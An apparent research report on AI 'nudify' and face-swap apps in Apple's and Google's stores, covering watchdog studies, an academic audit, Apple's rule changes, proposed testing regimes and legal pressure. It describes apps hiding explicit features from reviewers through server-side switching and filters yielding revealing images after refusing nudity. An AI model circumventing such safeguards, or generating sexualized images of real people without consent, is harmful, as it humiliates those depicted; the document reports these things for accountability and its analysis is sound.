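TTP counted any app that could show a woman naked, partly naked, or in as little clothing as a bikini, so its total includes both apps that made pornography and apps that did only what Grok had typically done on X. One app in Apple's store stripped a test figure naked at the tap of a button and also offered templates for pornographic videos. The iPhone version of another blocked a request to remove a woman's top and displayed a warning, but then showed her dancing in a bikini when asked. The first app plainly broke Apple's ban on pornography, but Apple would have needed its vaguer rules on creepy or humiliating content to act against the second.

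The count could be too low, because TTP used only free features and many apps offered more to subscribers. It could also be slightly too high, because TTP judged some apps that had no free features by the templates on their home screens.

Apple asked TTP for the list and declined to comment to the group, but it told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, while TTP counted 27. By either count, Apple removed more than half of the 47 apps within days of seeing the list, having earlier approved them for its store. Michelle Kuppersmith, who runs TTP's parent organisation, said in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), "Apple and Google are supposed to be vetting the apps in their stores."

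Apple also told CNBC that it had warned the developers of other apps on TTP's list that they risked removal if they didn't fix their violations, so xAI was not the only developer to get a warning instead of a removal. But Apple removed most of the apps on the list, and it told CNBC about its warnings to small developers in the same week that it described its warning to xAI only in a private letter. The contrast is less stark because Apple gave CNBC totals and not names, though a warning about such a widely discussed app was surely of more public interest.

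Some developers seem not to have known what their apps could do. The Polish maker of an app for trying on clothes told TTP that the app should not have produced a nude image, and he released a stricter Android version the same day. He said the iPhone version needed more work. A reviewer who tried such an app with ordinary photos and outfits would have seen nothing wrong.

The same explanation doesn't work for apps that displayed sexual templates when they opened. Their developers might have added the templates after Apple approved the apps, but anyone at Apple who opened the apps later could have seen the templates.

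### Search results, suggestions and ads

In April, the Tech Transparency Project looked at whether the stores were leading people to these apps. For *Dangerous by Design*, researchers set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, searched for seven terms related to undressing, face swaps or adult AI, and tested the first ten apps that came up for each, including any ads.

The searches produced 46 different apps in Apple's store, of which 18 (39%) could undress women. In Google's store, 20 of 49 (41%) could. These percentages would be far lower for photo apps in general, because most of the search terms were chosen to match what a person looking for a nudify app might use. But TTP used the same terms and tests in both stores, so the two results can be fairly compared. Apple's results were almost the same as Google's, despite Apple's claims about safety and Google's reputation for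 running a more open store.

Apple's autocomplete did worse than Google's. It suggested nothing for "nudify", but its suggestions for the other terms led the researchers to nine nudify apps, compared with two from Google's suggestions.

In three of the seven searches, Apple also showed an ad for a nudify app above all the other results. Apple sells and places every ad in its store, and its rules forbid ads that promote adult themes. One ad was for a face-swap app and appeared in a search for "face swap", an ordinary match. The other two appeared in searches for "deepfake" and "adult AI", terms that should have made Apple more careful about what it advertised.

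Apple's search ads and suggestions are harder to excuse than its approval of the apps. Apple can't try every possible request in every app, but it decides which searches produce ads and which words to suggest, and it can change both without testing apps or needing developers' cooperation. By October, Apple had blocked searches for five terms, including "nudify" and "undress", at least on the teenage accounts TTP was then using.

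In April, Apple declined to comment and did not answer TTP's questions about how the apps had passed review or what happened to the money they earned. It removed 15 apps after TTP and Bloomberg News sent it the findings. Google removed seven. In July, Apple removed several more after legal action over the apps, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026).

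Grok was the first result for several of the April searches, as it had been the first unpaid result for "nudify" in Apple's store in January. TTP tested the Grok app on both kinds of phone and left it out of the count because it now refused to remove women's clothes in uploaded photos. This is the best independent evidence that the app had improved since January, and it fits with the milder pictures NBC News was finding at about the same time.

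However, TTP found another app in Apple's store that sent users' photos to xAI for processing. When TTP asked the app to show a woman topless, it did. The developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he had been using Grok to generate the images and had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the settings, changed the app's name and raised its age rating, but kept using Grok. xAI did not respond to TTP.

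By spring, another developer in the App Store was using xAI's technology to offer what the Grok app now blocked. The Grok app's restrictions evidently did not apply to everyone who built on Grok, which shows the weakness of checking one app at a time.

### Face-swap apps

TTP used search terms that were likely to turn up bad apps. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown seem to have started with more ordinary ones, face-swapping apps that are mostly advertised as a way to make friends laugh. Indicator reported that they tested 155 of these by hand and found that 109, or 70%, could make nonconsensual nude images. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all, and the researchers put the remaining 30 in neither group.

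The study covers Apple's and Google's stores together, and Indicator gives no separate result for Apple. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), an academic paper on the problems of applying the law to such images, cites an audit, probably the same study, in which 70% of face-swap services had no technical safeguards against nudity.

Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that the scale was "pretty surprising" but the reasons were less so. The underlying AI models were not designed to prevent this use, and neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. A user can face-swap without asking the app to undress anyone, because the picture they supply already shows a nude body. A filter for suspicious words cannot catch this, so the app has to check the images instead.

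9to5Mac's *Report claims App Store hosts widespread nonconsensual AI undressing apps* pointed out that people made such fakes with ordinary editing software before generative AI. That took time and some skill, whereas an app now does it in seconds. Because the fakes are now so easy to make, it matters that the apps look harmless. A teenager who would never search for "nudify" may already have one on his phone.

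The result suggests that Apple's problem is much larger than a few dozen disreputable apps. If Apple removed every app that advertises undressing, it would still have a popular category in which most of the apps tested could do it. Apple could have caught this failure without a special investigation, since a single test with a nude image would have exposed most of these apps.

### What a 13-year-old could download

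For its third study, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) set up two accounts in each store for an imaginary 13-year-old American boy. It turned on parental controls for one account in each store, limiting it to apps rated suitable for his age and requiring a parent's approval for downloads and purchases. TTP then used 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. Because the most obvious terms were blocked, it relied mainly on innocent ones such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator".

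Across both stores, the accounts could download 135 apps that TTP classed as nudify apps. With parental controls on, the Apple account could still get 24 and the Google account 51, according to 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of The Guardian's report on the study. Apple did clearly better than Google, but 24 is a poor result for an account with parental controls.

The main weakness was the age ratings. Both stores base them on what developers say about their own apps, so a developer who doesn't disclose an app's sexual features gets a rating suitable for children, and parental controls then rely on that rating. One face-swap app was rated for ages four and up, although it advertised itself with an image of a woman performing oral sex. The researchers subscribed to it from a 13-year-old's account, and the linked parent account received no notice. A parent asked to approve a download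 would have seen the same misleading rating.

Apple removed 25 apps during TTP's study, and Google removed six. It is unclear whether Apple found any of the 25 itself. If it did, that would be rare evidence of Apple catching nudify apps without outside help. But the removed apps still worked on the researchers' phones, so a boy who had installed one before Apple removed it could have kept using it.

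Apple said in a statement to TTP, "We prohibit nudify apps on the App Store." It added that it removes developers who add such features after review, which it called a malicious bait-and-switch tactic. That may explain how some of the apps passed review, but not why an app with sexual advertising was rated for ages four and up.

### Whose $3.9 billion?

TTP reported that the 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion, a figure that has since spread in a misleading form. In December, Jenna Sherman wrote in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) that Apple and Google had made a combined $3.9 billion from "so-called 'nudify' apps, such as Grok". Sherman is campaign director of UltraViolet, the group behind the January letter to Apple.

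TTP's figure is the apps' own worldwide revenue, as measured by the analytics firm AppMagic. Even if Apple and Google had taken their maximum commission of 30% on all of it, they would have received about $1.2 billion together. TTP doesn't split the total by store, so Apple's share could be well under or over half.

The total also includes what people paid for the apps' other features. The three studies, which all use AppMagic's data for both stores combined, show how much this matters.

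| TTP study | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Average revenue per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | $1.8 million |
| April | About 38 | 483 million | $122 million | $3.2 million |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | $29 million |

In October TTP counted about twice as many apps as in January, but they had earned 33 times as much. The market for undressing people can't have grown that fast in nine months, so searches for photo editors and video generators probably brought in some very popular general-purpose apps. The $3.9 billion would then include payments for ordinary edits, such as tidying up holiday photos, as well as payments to undress people.

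The October count also includes apps that could add a bikini or lingerie to a photo, along with those that made nudes, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). That broad definition of a nudify app is reasonable in a study of what children can reach, and a girl is wronged when classmates share a fake lingerie picture of her, whatever the app's main purpose. But the definition makes the total even less useful as a measure of what anyone earns from abuse.

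Nobody has published a figure for that. An accurate claim would be that Apple and Google took a commission on apps that together earned $3.9 billion and could also be used to undress people. This is still embarrassing for both companies, especially since Apple also sold ads for some such apps.

Calling Grok a nudify app is also a mistake, or at least an exaggeration. It is a general-purpose chatbot, though it behaved like a nudify app in January and two states allege that it still can. TTP had tested Grok and deliberately left it out of its April count. Sherman also writes that an estimated 3.5 million people were sexualized in the Grok crisis, but the published estimates count images, not people.

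### The rules of 16 October

Apple changed its App Review Guidelines on 16 October, three days after TTP asked it to comment on the children's study. The timing suggests that TTP's request at least sped up the changes. Apple may already have been working on them, because it had received complaints about these apps all year, including letters from San Francisco demanding their removal.

Apple announced the changes in a short post for developers and added them to the guidelines the same day. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) compared the two texts and found slight differences.

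The first change is to guideline 1.2, on content that users create. According to the post, the moderation rules "now explicitly cover nonconsensual intimate imagery", including AI-generated images, and apps must proactively prevent it and remove it. The guideline itself is less direct. It lists such imagery among the "particular challenges" of apps that let users create or share content, and requires much the same safeguards as before, such as filtering and reporting. It also makes developers responsible for removing content that breaks the rule.

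Guideline 1.2 now names "AI content creation apps" alongside social media. This may be the more useful addition, because the maker of an image generator can no longer argue that the rule was meant only for content posted by people.

Developers who lack proper safeguards, or who don't fix violations "after notice", may now be in breach of Apple's code of conduct for developers and, according to Apple's post, risk removal from the store. "After notice" roughly describes how Apple treated Grok, and Apple has now written that patient approach into the rule. The wording Rijo quotes doesn't say how long developers have to fix violations.

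It is also unclear whether the new wording covers the pictures that caused the January scandal. Apple's post describes nudification apps as ones that "create sexually explicit images of real individuals without their consent". That would leave out fake bikini pictures, though the phrase "intimate imagery" might be broad enough to include them.

Whether store rules cover fake bikini pictures matters more now that some apps make those instead of nudes. TTP retested three apps in Google's store that had made nudes in January. All three had stopped, but they would still put a woman in a bikini. TTP could cite Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. The maker of an AI companion app in that store, which refused to make a topless picture but agreed to make one in a bikini, replied that swimwear "is not sexual content under any standard definition". Apple could have settled the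 question for its own store by naming fake pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear in its rule.

The second change, guideline 2.5.19, deals with bait-and-switch apps, which appear harmless during Apple's review but reveal another purpose, such as undressing people, once approved. According to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026), Apple can remove such an app and expel its developer from the developer program.

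None of this was new in substance. In its November 2025 rules, Apple already banned hidden features and threatened to remove and expel developers who tricked App Review. In its October post, Apple itself describes both nudification apps and bait-and-switch as long prohibited. Sherman also points this out and calls the new guideline "the floor, not the ceiling". A clearer rule makes it easier for Apple to justify a removal and harder for a developer to plead ignorance. But developers who set out to deceive Apple's reviewers already knew they were breaking the rules, so the chance of being caught is what deters them.

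Apple closed about 193,000 developer accounts last year, according to Rijo. That total covers every kind of offence, and Apple hasn't said how many of the accounts belonged to makers of nudify apps.

Under the third change, apps that facilitate human trafficking or the exploitation of children now face removal from the App Store and a block on distribution by other routes, such as the rival marketplaces that Apple must allow in the European Union. The block could affect an app used to make sexual images of children, but Apple has not extended it to apps that undress adults.

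### The network of hidden apps

On 2 November, less than three weeks after Apple published the new rules, WIRED reported on a large network of apps built to get round them. AI Forensics, the nonprofit that had studied Grok's images in January, traced the apps through their websites and advertising. They looked like everyday AI tools, such as ones for trying out hairstyles or making pet portraits, but showed some users a second set of features for making sexual images of people. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) summarised the WIRED article and the AI Forensics report for the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞.

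A user or reviewer who installed one of these apps from the store could have used it without seeing the sexual features. The people who did see them had often come through an ad. The researchers identified more than 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms since January that fitted the network's pattern. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the investigation traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

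AI Forensics found records of 444 apps in the network, but they were not all in the stores at once. On 11 September, 21 of them were still in Apple's store and 27 in Google's. Sherman was therefore wrong to say that the two companies "continue to host" a network of more than 400 apps.

The gap between 444 and 21 might count in Apple's favour if Apple had found and removed many of the other apps. But some may have been only in Google's store, and developers may have withdrawn others themselves and replaced them with new ones. The published numbers don't show how many Apple removed.

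Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed the rules when it reviewed them, and that developers had later changed the web content they displayed. Apple removed 19 of them after WIRED gave it a list of the web addresses involved. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) likewise reports that the removals followed the investigation. Google did not comment, but WIRED found that Google had removed most of the apps in its store before the reporters contacted it.

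Apple's explanation is plausible, and it is a better defence here than for the apps TTP found, because reviewers can't see a feature that the developer hasn't switched on yet. But it doesn't justify what Apple did after the review. A small nonprofit had connected the apps using public traces, and Apple was in a better position to do so because it knows who submits each app and can inspect its code. Google apparently made the connection for most of the apps in its own store.

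Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the same web addresses and stopped 209 apps from advertising on its platforms. If an app looks harmless in the store but is advertised elsewhere as a way to undress people, anyone who reads its ads can catch it without opening the app.

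## What can an app store control in an AI image generator?

Apple decides whether people can download an AI image generator from its store, but it has much less control over the images the generator produces. When someone asks the Grok app to alter a photo, the app sends the photo and the request to xAI's servers. The model and the filters meant to block forbidden requests run there, and the app displays the result. Apple can test what the servers return during App Review, but if xAI loosens a filter the next day, the app on the phone stays the same and Apple receives no update to check.

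The same arrangement means that xAI could have fixed Grok for every user in January without waiting for Apple.

### Why one review is not enough

Most image apps probably run their models on remote servers. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026), the academic audit that found 70% of face-swap apps had no safeguard against nudity, also examined the apps' privacy policies. Of the 98 apps whose policies mentioned facial data, 81 processed it on remote servers and 17 on the phone. An app that includes its model is easier to review, because what Apple tests is closer to what users get. But if the app turns out to be harmful, installed copies can keep working even after the developer shuts down its servers.

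Apple bans apps from downloading code that adds or changes features. An image generator's server sends the app a picture, not code, so loosening the server's filter doesn't clearly break that rule. The ban on hidden features, which Apple moved to guideline 2.5.19 in October, fits a developer who deliberately turns on a tool for undressing people in photos after approval, but it fits poorly when a company retrains its model and finds that the new version refuses less often.

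Servers can also treat users differently. Bouchaud examined the code behind the network of disguised nudify apps that WIRED exposed in November. Each newly installed app sent a server details about the user, such as their language and where they had come from, and the server's reply determined whether the app showed its explicit version or its innocent one. Arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger, according to WIRED passages quoted in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026). X announced a milder version of this in January, saying Grok would stop undressing people where the law forbids it. Testing Grok in London would then reveal little about what it does in a country without such a law.

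Some apps make the filter optional. When the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) asked an iPhone app called AI Replace & Remove to take off a woman's top, a message warned that the "security check" was off and asked the user to confirm being over 18. The app then produced a thumbnail showing her fully nude. Other developers use filters from outside suppliers. The maker of Collart, an image and video generator, told TTP that it was adding an OpenAI moderation tool to check users' requests. An app may therefore combine one company's model with another's filter, and either supplier can change what the app produces without any action by the developer.

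Apple can trace some of these connections because its rules require an app to tell users, and get their permission, before it shares personal data with another company's AI. The app that TTP found making nudes with xAI's model displayed such a notice, naming xAI. If Apple kept a list of which apps use which supplier, it could respond to a failure in one app by retesting the others that use the same supplier.

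Tsai argues that App Review can't defend against bait-and-switch and "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". Tsai is right about features that a developer switches on later, but too lenient on Apple about the many apps that fail without any deception. Daffalla and colleagues tested apps from both stores, and those from Apple's did worse. Of the 85 iPhone apps they tested, 68 put a clothed person's face on a nude body in every test.

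### Apple's tools compared

Apple can do more than reject or remove an app. The table lists its main options. The speeds are partly inference because they depend on how quickly Apple decides.

| Tool | Whom it affects | How fast it works | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an update | The developer, and users waiting for the new version | At the next submission | The version already in the store and everything on the servers |
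| Removing the app | People who don't have it yet; existing users lose updates | Within hours of a decision | Installed copies, the website and Android |
| Ending the developer account | Every app on that account | Probably as fast as removal | Installed copies, websites, Android and any accounts under other names |
| Withdrawing in-app payments | People who want to buy through the app | At once for new purchases, later for people who have already paid | Free features and subscriptions bought elsewhere |
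| Raising the age rating | Children whose accounts have age limits | At the next download | Adult users, and the people in the photos |
| Blocking search terms and ads | People looking for such an app in the store | At once | Direct links, innocent search terms and ads on other platforms |

How much pressure Apple can apply by rejecting an update depends on how much the developer needs it. xAI wanted Apple to approve a new version of Grok in January, which gave Apple leverage. A developer who is happy with the current app and can make other changes from a server could ignore a rejection for months. Apple would then have to threaten removal, as it did with Grok.

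An app removed from one store can remain available in another. Android Authority reported that DreamFace, a video generator that had readily made nudes when TTP tested it, was gone from Apple's store but still on Google Play. By TTP's spring retest, the Android version had stopped making nudes. Losing the iPhone app may have persuaded the developer to add a filter, although the bad publicity alone could have been enough.

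Closing a developer's account is the harshest penalty for an established company, which can't easily come back under another name, but it deters anonymous developers less. The network that WIRED exposed had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens in a week. Removing such a network's apps one at a time achieves little, and closing one account doesn't achieve much more unless Apple can find the others.

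Apple's guidelines don't list withdrawing in-app payments as a separate penalty, but Apple does review what apps sell. Blocking these payments would affect only some nudify apps. In the face-swap audit, 61 of the 109 unsafe apps required a purchase, so the other 48 could have continued as before. The measure would have worked better against X after the January paywall, when virtually everyone making images with @Grok was a paying user. Even then, people who had subscribed on X's website would have kept access unless Apple also made X remove the feature from the app.

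WIRED reported that users of the disguised apps could pay with Apple Pay. Apple Pay is separate from in-app purchase and also works on websites, so refusing to process a developer's payments is one of the few steps Apple could take that might affect a nudify website.

Age ratings help keep children from using an app, but they don't protect the people in the pictures, because an adult can still upload a girl's photo to an app correctly rated for adults. TTP's April study found 31 nudify apps across both stores that were rated suitable for minors. Since 16 November, developers who submit an update have had to tell Apple whether their app includes location sharing, and whether it includes dating features or virtual companions that offer sexual or romantic content, according to Apple's developer announcements page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. An app with dating features or such a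 companion gets a minimum rating of 18+. Neither new question covers whether the app can edit photos of real people.

Apple's rules let it change inappropriate search keywords at any time, but this mostly helps people who might otherwise find such an app by accident. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudification tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. Changes to the App Store can't stop teenagers who already know how to reach these tools through messaging apps or websites, and Chad Steel, who led the survey, said in Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) that many do.

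### If Apple had removed both apps on 10 January

If Apple had done what the senators asked the day after they wrote, it would have acted just after X limited @Grok's images to paying users and before X announced its filter for pictures of real people on 14 January. Nobody tried this, so the following is reasoning from how the services worked.

iPhone owners who already had the apps would have noticed little until the apps needed an update. The Grok app would still have sent their requests to xAI's servers, and the servers would have sent back images. Inside X, subscribers could still have called on @Grok, and free users would still have had the "Edit image" feature. Someone without either app could have opened Grok's website in Safari. Android and computer users would have been unaffected.

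Removing the apps from the App Store would have stopped only people who wanted to install them on an iPhone and wouldn't use the website instead. There may have been many such people that week, because Grok was climbing towards third place among all free apps, but there is no public count of how many newcomers used it to make undressed images of people. If Google had also removed the apps, new Android users would have faced the same obstacle. Installed copies and the websites would still have worked, so the number of images would probably not have fallen much in the first few days.

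xAI would have lost downloads at the moment when demand was highest. It would also have lost some subscription income, though the available figures allow only a rough upper limit. If all of X's estimated 1.3 to 3.7 million subscribers had paid $10 a month through an iPhone, the company would have received between $9 million and $26 million a month after Apple's 30%. The actual loss would have been far smaller, because some subscribers paid in other ways and those who already had the app would have had little reason to cancel. There is no comparable public figure for the Grok app.

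Removal would have taken Grok off the App Store charts, which might have mattered more to Musk than the lost money. When he threatened to sue Apple in August 2025, he boasted that Grok ranked fifth among all apps (Fortune, 2025).

So removing the apps could have protected many people only by persuading xAI to change its servers. xAI might have done so quickly, since it made concessions that same month to countries that had blocked Grok. If Musk had refused, Apple would have had no other way to stop the images, and women would have kept finding fakes of themselves under their posts.

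### The line between a nudify app and a general-purpose generator

TTP left Grok out of its April count of nudify apps because Grok refused to undress the women in the test photos, not because it is a famous chatbot with many other uses. By the same standard, Grok would surely have been counted in early January.

An app store can judge an app better by its behaviour than by its developer's description. None of the 155 face-swap apps in the academic audit advertised itself as a nudify app. Neither popular apps nor apps whose terms of use told users to get the consent of the people in their photos were more likely to have a working filter. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit pictures but still generated one.

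An app's capabilities would also be a poor test, because banning every app that could in theory produce a fake nude would remove much of the photo-editing category. Apps that undress people often use inpainting, in which AI fills in a selected part of a picture. Adobe's Photoshop offers the same technique as "generative fill", and people use it to remove strangers from holiday photos.

Knowing what share of an app's output is abusive would be more informative, but in most generators only the company can see what people make. The @Grok account is an exception because its output is public.

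The remaining option is to test how an app responds to requests. This is easy for a nudify app, since one plain request is usually enough to identify it. Users can ask a general-purpose generator for anything, in any wording, so its refusal of one request is little evidence of how it would respond to others. In TTP's tests, Talkie, an AI companion app on Google Play, refused to remove a woman's top but quickly put her in a red bikini when asked. The video generator Vidu did the same. TTP doesn't say whether it also asked Grok for a bikini. NBC News found at about that time that some users could still get Grok to put women in revealing clothes, so Grok might have joined the list under a stricter test.

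Consent makes the judgement harder still. A woman may want to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it, and a stranger may submit the same photo of her with the same prompt. The app can't reliably tell them apart. A developer can refuse all such edits to photos of real people, or allow them and accept that some users will abuse the feature. Refusal seems the better default for sexual or revealing edits, because the shopper loses a convenience while the woman in the stranger's photo may be publicly humiliated. Refusal would still restrict legitimate uses, so developers of clothing apps would have good reason to ask Apple exactly which edits they must refuse.

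### What better testing would involve

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that Apple and Google periodically test a sample of image apps by trying to misuse them. Their own method shows that this is practical. They used AI-made pictures of a light-skinned man and woman and a dark-skinned man and woman, and tried to put each face on an AI-made nude body.

Using four test pairs exposed failures that a single pair could have missed. Of the 16 apps that blocked only some of the swaps, half failed only on people with dark skin. By the audit's figures, a reviewer who tested only the light-skinned woman would have passed 12 of the 16. Reface, the most popular app in the study, was among them and failed on the dark-skinned man. Its lawyer told TTP that Google had investigated Reface after TTP's January report and found it "in full compliance" with its policies. The two checks may have tested different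 things at different times, but a company's statement that an app has passed means little unless people know what the test was.

Apple could easily afford to test simple face-swap apps. Checking 1,000 of them every month, at an hour each, would take six or seven people working full-time. The testers would have to use ordinary accounts in several countries and sometimes arrive through ads, so that a server couldn't identify them as testers. They would also need to repeat the tests without warning, because a developer can weaken a filter at any time.

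General-purpose generators would need many more tests. If a filter fails once in every 100 attempts, it will still pass 100 tests in a row more than a third of the time. A tester needs about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Software could send most of the requests and sort the results, and people could check the doubtful ones, much as researchers sorted Grok's public images in January. Apple would have to keep the wording of the requests secret, or developers could block only those phrases.

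Apple would then have to decide how many failures to tolerate. No filter on an open-ended generator is likely to block every prohibited image, so a rule that allowed no failures would let Apple remove any such app whenever it chose. But even a low failure rate can mean many victims. In early January, Genevieve Oh measured @Grok making about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, or some 160,000 a day at that rate. If users had kept asking at that pace, a filter that stopped 99% of those images would still have let through about 1,600 a day. Someone who tried 20 versions of a request would have had roughly an 18% chance of getting at least one picture, assuming each attempt was independent.

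A sensible standard would vary with the request. An app should never comply when a user plainly asks it to undress the person in an uploaded photo, and one confirmed failure should be enough for Apple to demand a fix. For disguised requests, Apple could allow a small failure rate, lower it as filters improve, and require limits on how often one account can try. For a service as large as Grok, Apple should consider the likely number of images that get past the filters as well as the failure rate.

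Sexual images of children need stricter rules but are the hardest to test for, because making them can be a crime even for a researcher. Some specialists have asked lawmakers to protect people who test AI models for such images in good faith. Daffalla and colleagues want similar protection for tests that use AI-made nudes of adults, because a company's lawyers may otherwise advise against them.

Rules without testing seem to achieve less. At the time of the audit, Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule for them. The researchers suggest this may explain why 59% of the Android apps failed every test, compared with 80% of the iPhone apps. If so, Apple's decision in October to name AI content creation apps in its guidelines should help. But most of the Android apps failed even though Google's rule already forbade what they did, so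 new wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

Outside testers would make the results more credible, especially if they could publish them without Apple's permission. TTP and the universities already do some of this testing, but they choose their own samples, and Apple doesn't have to respond to them. Apple could fund such tests and promise to answer the findings within a fixed time. It would have to accept some embarrassment, and testers would have to give developers a fair chance to dispute a result.

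Apple also publishes too little for anyone to judge its enforcement. In October, Apple announced that it had kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers in the previous year, but it didn't specify how many were nudify apps. A useful report would include the number of nudify apps Apple rejected before release, the number it later found itself, and the number it removed only after outsiders complained, along with how long each removal took. Apple could publish all of this without naming small developers who made honest mistakes.

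There is a case for Apple to publish more about its enforcement against apps as widely used as Grok. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes a revised Apple policy under which a developer must remove forbidden content and submit a plan for improvement, and may lose its place in the store until it complies. Apple privately followed a similar process with Grok. It could make that process public by announcing the date of the notice, the rule at issue and the deadline.

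### The danger of giving Apple more power

Apple already decides what more than a billion people can easily install on their phones, and all of this would add to its power. Its ban on pornography made by and for consenting adults goes well beyond protecting people from fakes. A developer threatened with removal may also block too much, as Tumblr did in 2018.

Apple's guidelines deliberately give it wide discretion. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review, says he wrote them and kept them vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't exploit the exact wording. In posts quoted by Tsai, he argues that this is fair only if the reviewer tells the developer what was wrong. Otherwise, he writes, "the gray area becomes a trap." He describes a notice that ended an AI photo app developer's account for manipulative or misleading behaviour but didn't specify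 an app, a version or a date.

Shoemaker says that in his time a separate fraud team decided whether a developer was dishonest. He believes that App Review has made these decisions itself since the middle of 2026, so that the people annoyed by a developer's tenth submission also judge that developer's honesty. Shoemaker is judging from outside, and Apple may have had evidence it didn't disclose. But a developer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is, and Apple will be tempted to explain even less because it needs to catch people who disguise nudify apps.

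Apple also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It offers its own image generator, Image Playground, and plans to charge for heavier use of these features. A strict standard for other companies' generators could push users towards Apple's, whether or not Apple intended that. Musk's companies made a similar complaint about ChatGPT. Apple should have to put its own tools through the same tests and publish those results too.

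The ICEBlock case is another reason for caution, because it shows that officials can pressure a company with wide discretion into doing what they might not be able to order themselves. Daffalla and colleagues warn that American laws requiring safety filters could face First Amendment challenges, and conclude that the stores are better placed to act. They may be right about what would work fastest, but a store that can restrict more than Congress can, and with less explanation, needs tighter limits than Apple has so far accepted.

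A narrow rule would reduce the danger. It could cover sexual or revealing fakes of identifiable people made without their consent, and leave invented figures and people who consent to Apple's other rules. Apple could tell the developer which output broke the rule, set a short, fixed deadline for a fix except in the most serious cases, and send appeals to someone outside App Review. xAI would have found it harder to call such a decision censorship, and a small developer accused by mistake would have had a chance to show the error.

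## Can Apple be held legally responsible for what these apps do?

Apple could possibly be held responsible, but no court has done so yet, and there is no public sign that any American prosecutor has sued it over nudify apps or Grok. During 2026 its critics went from asking Apple to follow its own rules to accusing it of breaking the law. The most serious attempt to hold it responsible came from San Francisco's city attorney, who argued in July that Apple was helping to sell illegal images by carrying the apps and handling their payments.

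That argument is strongest for apps that a prosecutor has already pointed out to Apple. It is weaker as a way to make Apple search its whole store, and it is a poor fit for most of what Grok posted on X in January.

### From appeals to legal threats

Senator Ossoff (2026), a Democrat from Georgia, sent Tim Cook six questions about nudify apps on 1 April and asked for answers by 1 May. He argued that a company is "complicit" if it lets others use its services to distribute or advertise such apps. This was a moral claim, and he didn't accuse Apple of breaking any particular law. He wanted the answers to help him decide what new laws to propose.

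Apple's replies would have filled several gaps in the public record. Ossoff asked how many people Apple employs to find these apps, how many reports it gets from users, and how many of the apps it has found on its own. He also asked about nudify services that use Apple's sign-on system, which lets people log in to outside apps and websites with their Apple accounts. Apple has a little power over websites that use this system because it can withdraw the login, though users could register another way.

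No reply from Apple has become public. A Senate committee can subpoena a company for answers, but a single senator can't. Ossoff wrote alone and was a member of the minority party.

In January, 28 campaign groups asked Apple to act. On 19 May, a coalition of 55 groups led by UltraViolet Action asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter. State attorneys general can demand documents and sue.

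Sherman recalls that 47 attorneys general wrote to leading technology and financial companies in August 2025 about nonconsensual sexual images, and the coalition complained that the companies had ignored them. UltraViolet Action later sent the attorneys general a second letter, from more than 12,000 people. Sherman points to the $17 billion settlement that Meta reached with a group of attorneys general in August 2026 as a sign of what they could do to Apple. But that case was about harm from Meta's own social networks, whereas Apple would be answering for apps that other companies made.

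### San Francisco's letters

In 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular undressing websites. One operator, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). In July 2026 Chiu turned to the companies that distribute such tools and collect the money.

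His office sent letters to Apple and Google naming 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. The apps were mostly advertised as face-swapping tools, and users discovered the sexual features after opening them. One app had more than a million downloads, and its website offered picture styles such as "bikini queen curvy".

TechSpot reported that Chiu wanted both companies to remove the apps, stop processing payments for the developers, and carry out regular reviews so that replacements didn't appear. The letters gave them 28 days. TechSpot describes this as time to explain how they would comply, while *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026), a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes, describes it as a deadline for removing the apps. TechSpot's version is more likely, because Chiu also gave Meta 28 days for a first written response when he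 contacted it about a related problem in September.

Malwarebytes dates the letters to Friday 17 July, but TechSpot and ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues* both say Chiu sent them on Thursday, which was the 16th. The later date probably comes from the WIRED article that broke the story, which Chiu's office dates to 17 July. If the letters went out on the 16th, the 28 days ended on 13 August.

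Chiu demanded that Apple remove the apps, which Apple could refuse to do at the risk of a lawsuit. Only a court could order their removal, so the 9to5Mac headline *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* overstates what happened.

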